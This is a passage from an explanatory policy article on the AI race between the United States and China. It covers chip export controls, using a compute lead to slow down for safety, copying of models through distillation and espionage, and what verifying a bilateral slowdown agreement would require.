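The second danger is that controls on exporting advanced chips to China might fail. If the American advantage halved, the company with a 19% share would have half as much research compute as its Chinese rival. Amodei wants to keep the controls, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the opposite side in the debate about China all year, according to Parekh. People who want to slow American research therefore have a reason to care about chip sales even if they don't otherwise see China as a threat.

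The third danger is that the United States might misjudge its position and fall behind by accident. Parrack answers that it doesn't have to slow down to China's pace. It could use, say, twice as much compute for research as China does, which would let its lead grow, and use the rest for safety and security. To do this, it would need to know fairly well what China is doing. If it made a mistake, it could also move chips back to research, though that would help less if China already had much better algorithms.

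The compute advantage would let American companies slow down moderately without falling behind China, but it can't make the world go slower than China chooses to go. Lifland objects that the American lead is far shorter than the slowdown he thinks necessary, and he criticises Amodei for apparently assuming that domestic measures could be enough. Parrack's argument doesn't remove this objection, because an American company that matches China's research speed still approaches superintelligence at that speed.

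### Would China slow down as well?

China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement, because its companies, like the follower in Gan's model, would have less to copy if American companies released fewer advances. Chinese companies can learn from American models by distillation, which means training their own models on the output of stronger ones. Spies can also steal algorithms or the models themselves. Parrack warns that such copying could erase much or all of the American lead overnight.

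These effects partly conflict with Parrack's other recommendation, to use the extra time to protect American companies against espionage. Better security preserves the lead, but it also makes China rely more on its own research, so a later American slowdown would do less to slow China. Distillation from public models would continue despite better security unless companies restricted access to them.

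Publicly, the US and Chinese governments have gone no further than cooperating on accidents. Amodei praises steps the White House took in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline could help keep an accident from becoming a conflict, and China's participation would suggest that it shares some of the concern. But a hotline doesn't commit either country to slowing down, and no Chinese company signed the White House accord.

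An agreement to slow AI development would need much more verification than a hotline would. Evaluators inside American companies can check American promises, but China would have to trust their reports and accept similar checks on its own companies. No court could fine either government for cheating. Each would mainly rely on the threat to resume its own research, which works only if inspectors find a secret project before it takes the lead.

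Lifland would have the United States pause AI development before any such agreement, partly to show China that it is serious. If China seemed determined to race whatever the United States offered, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind, while trying to slow China's progress by other means.
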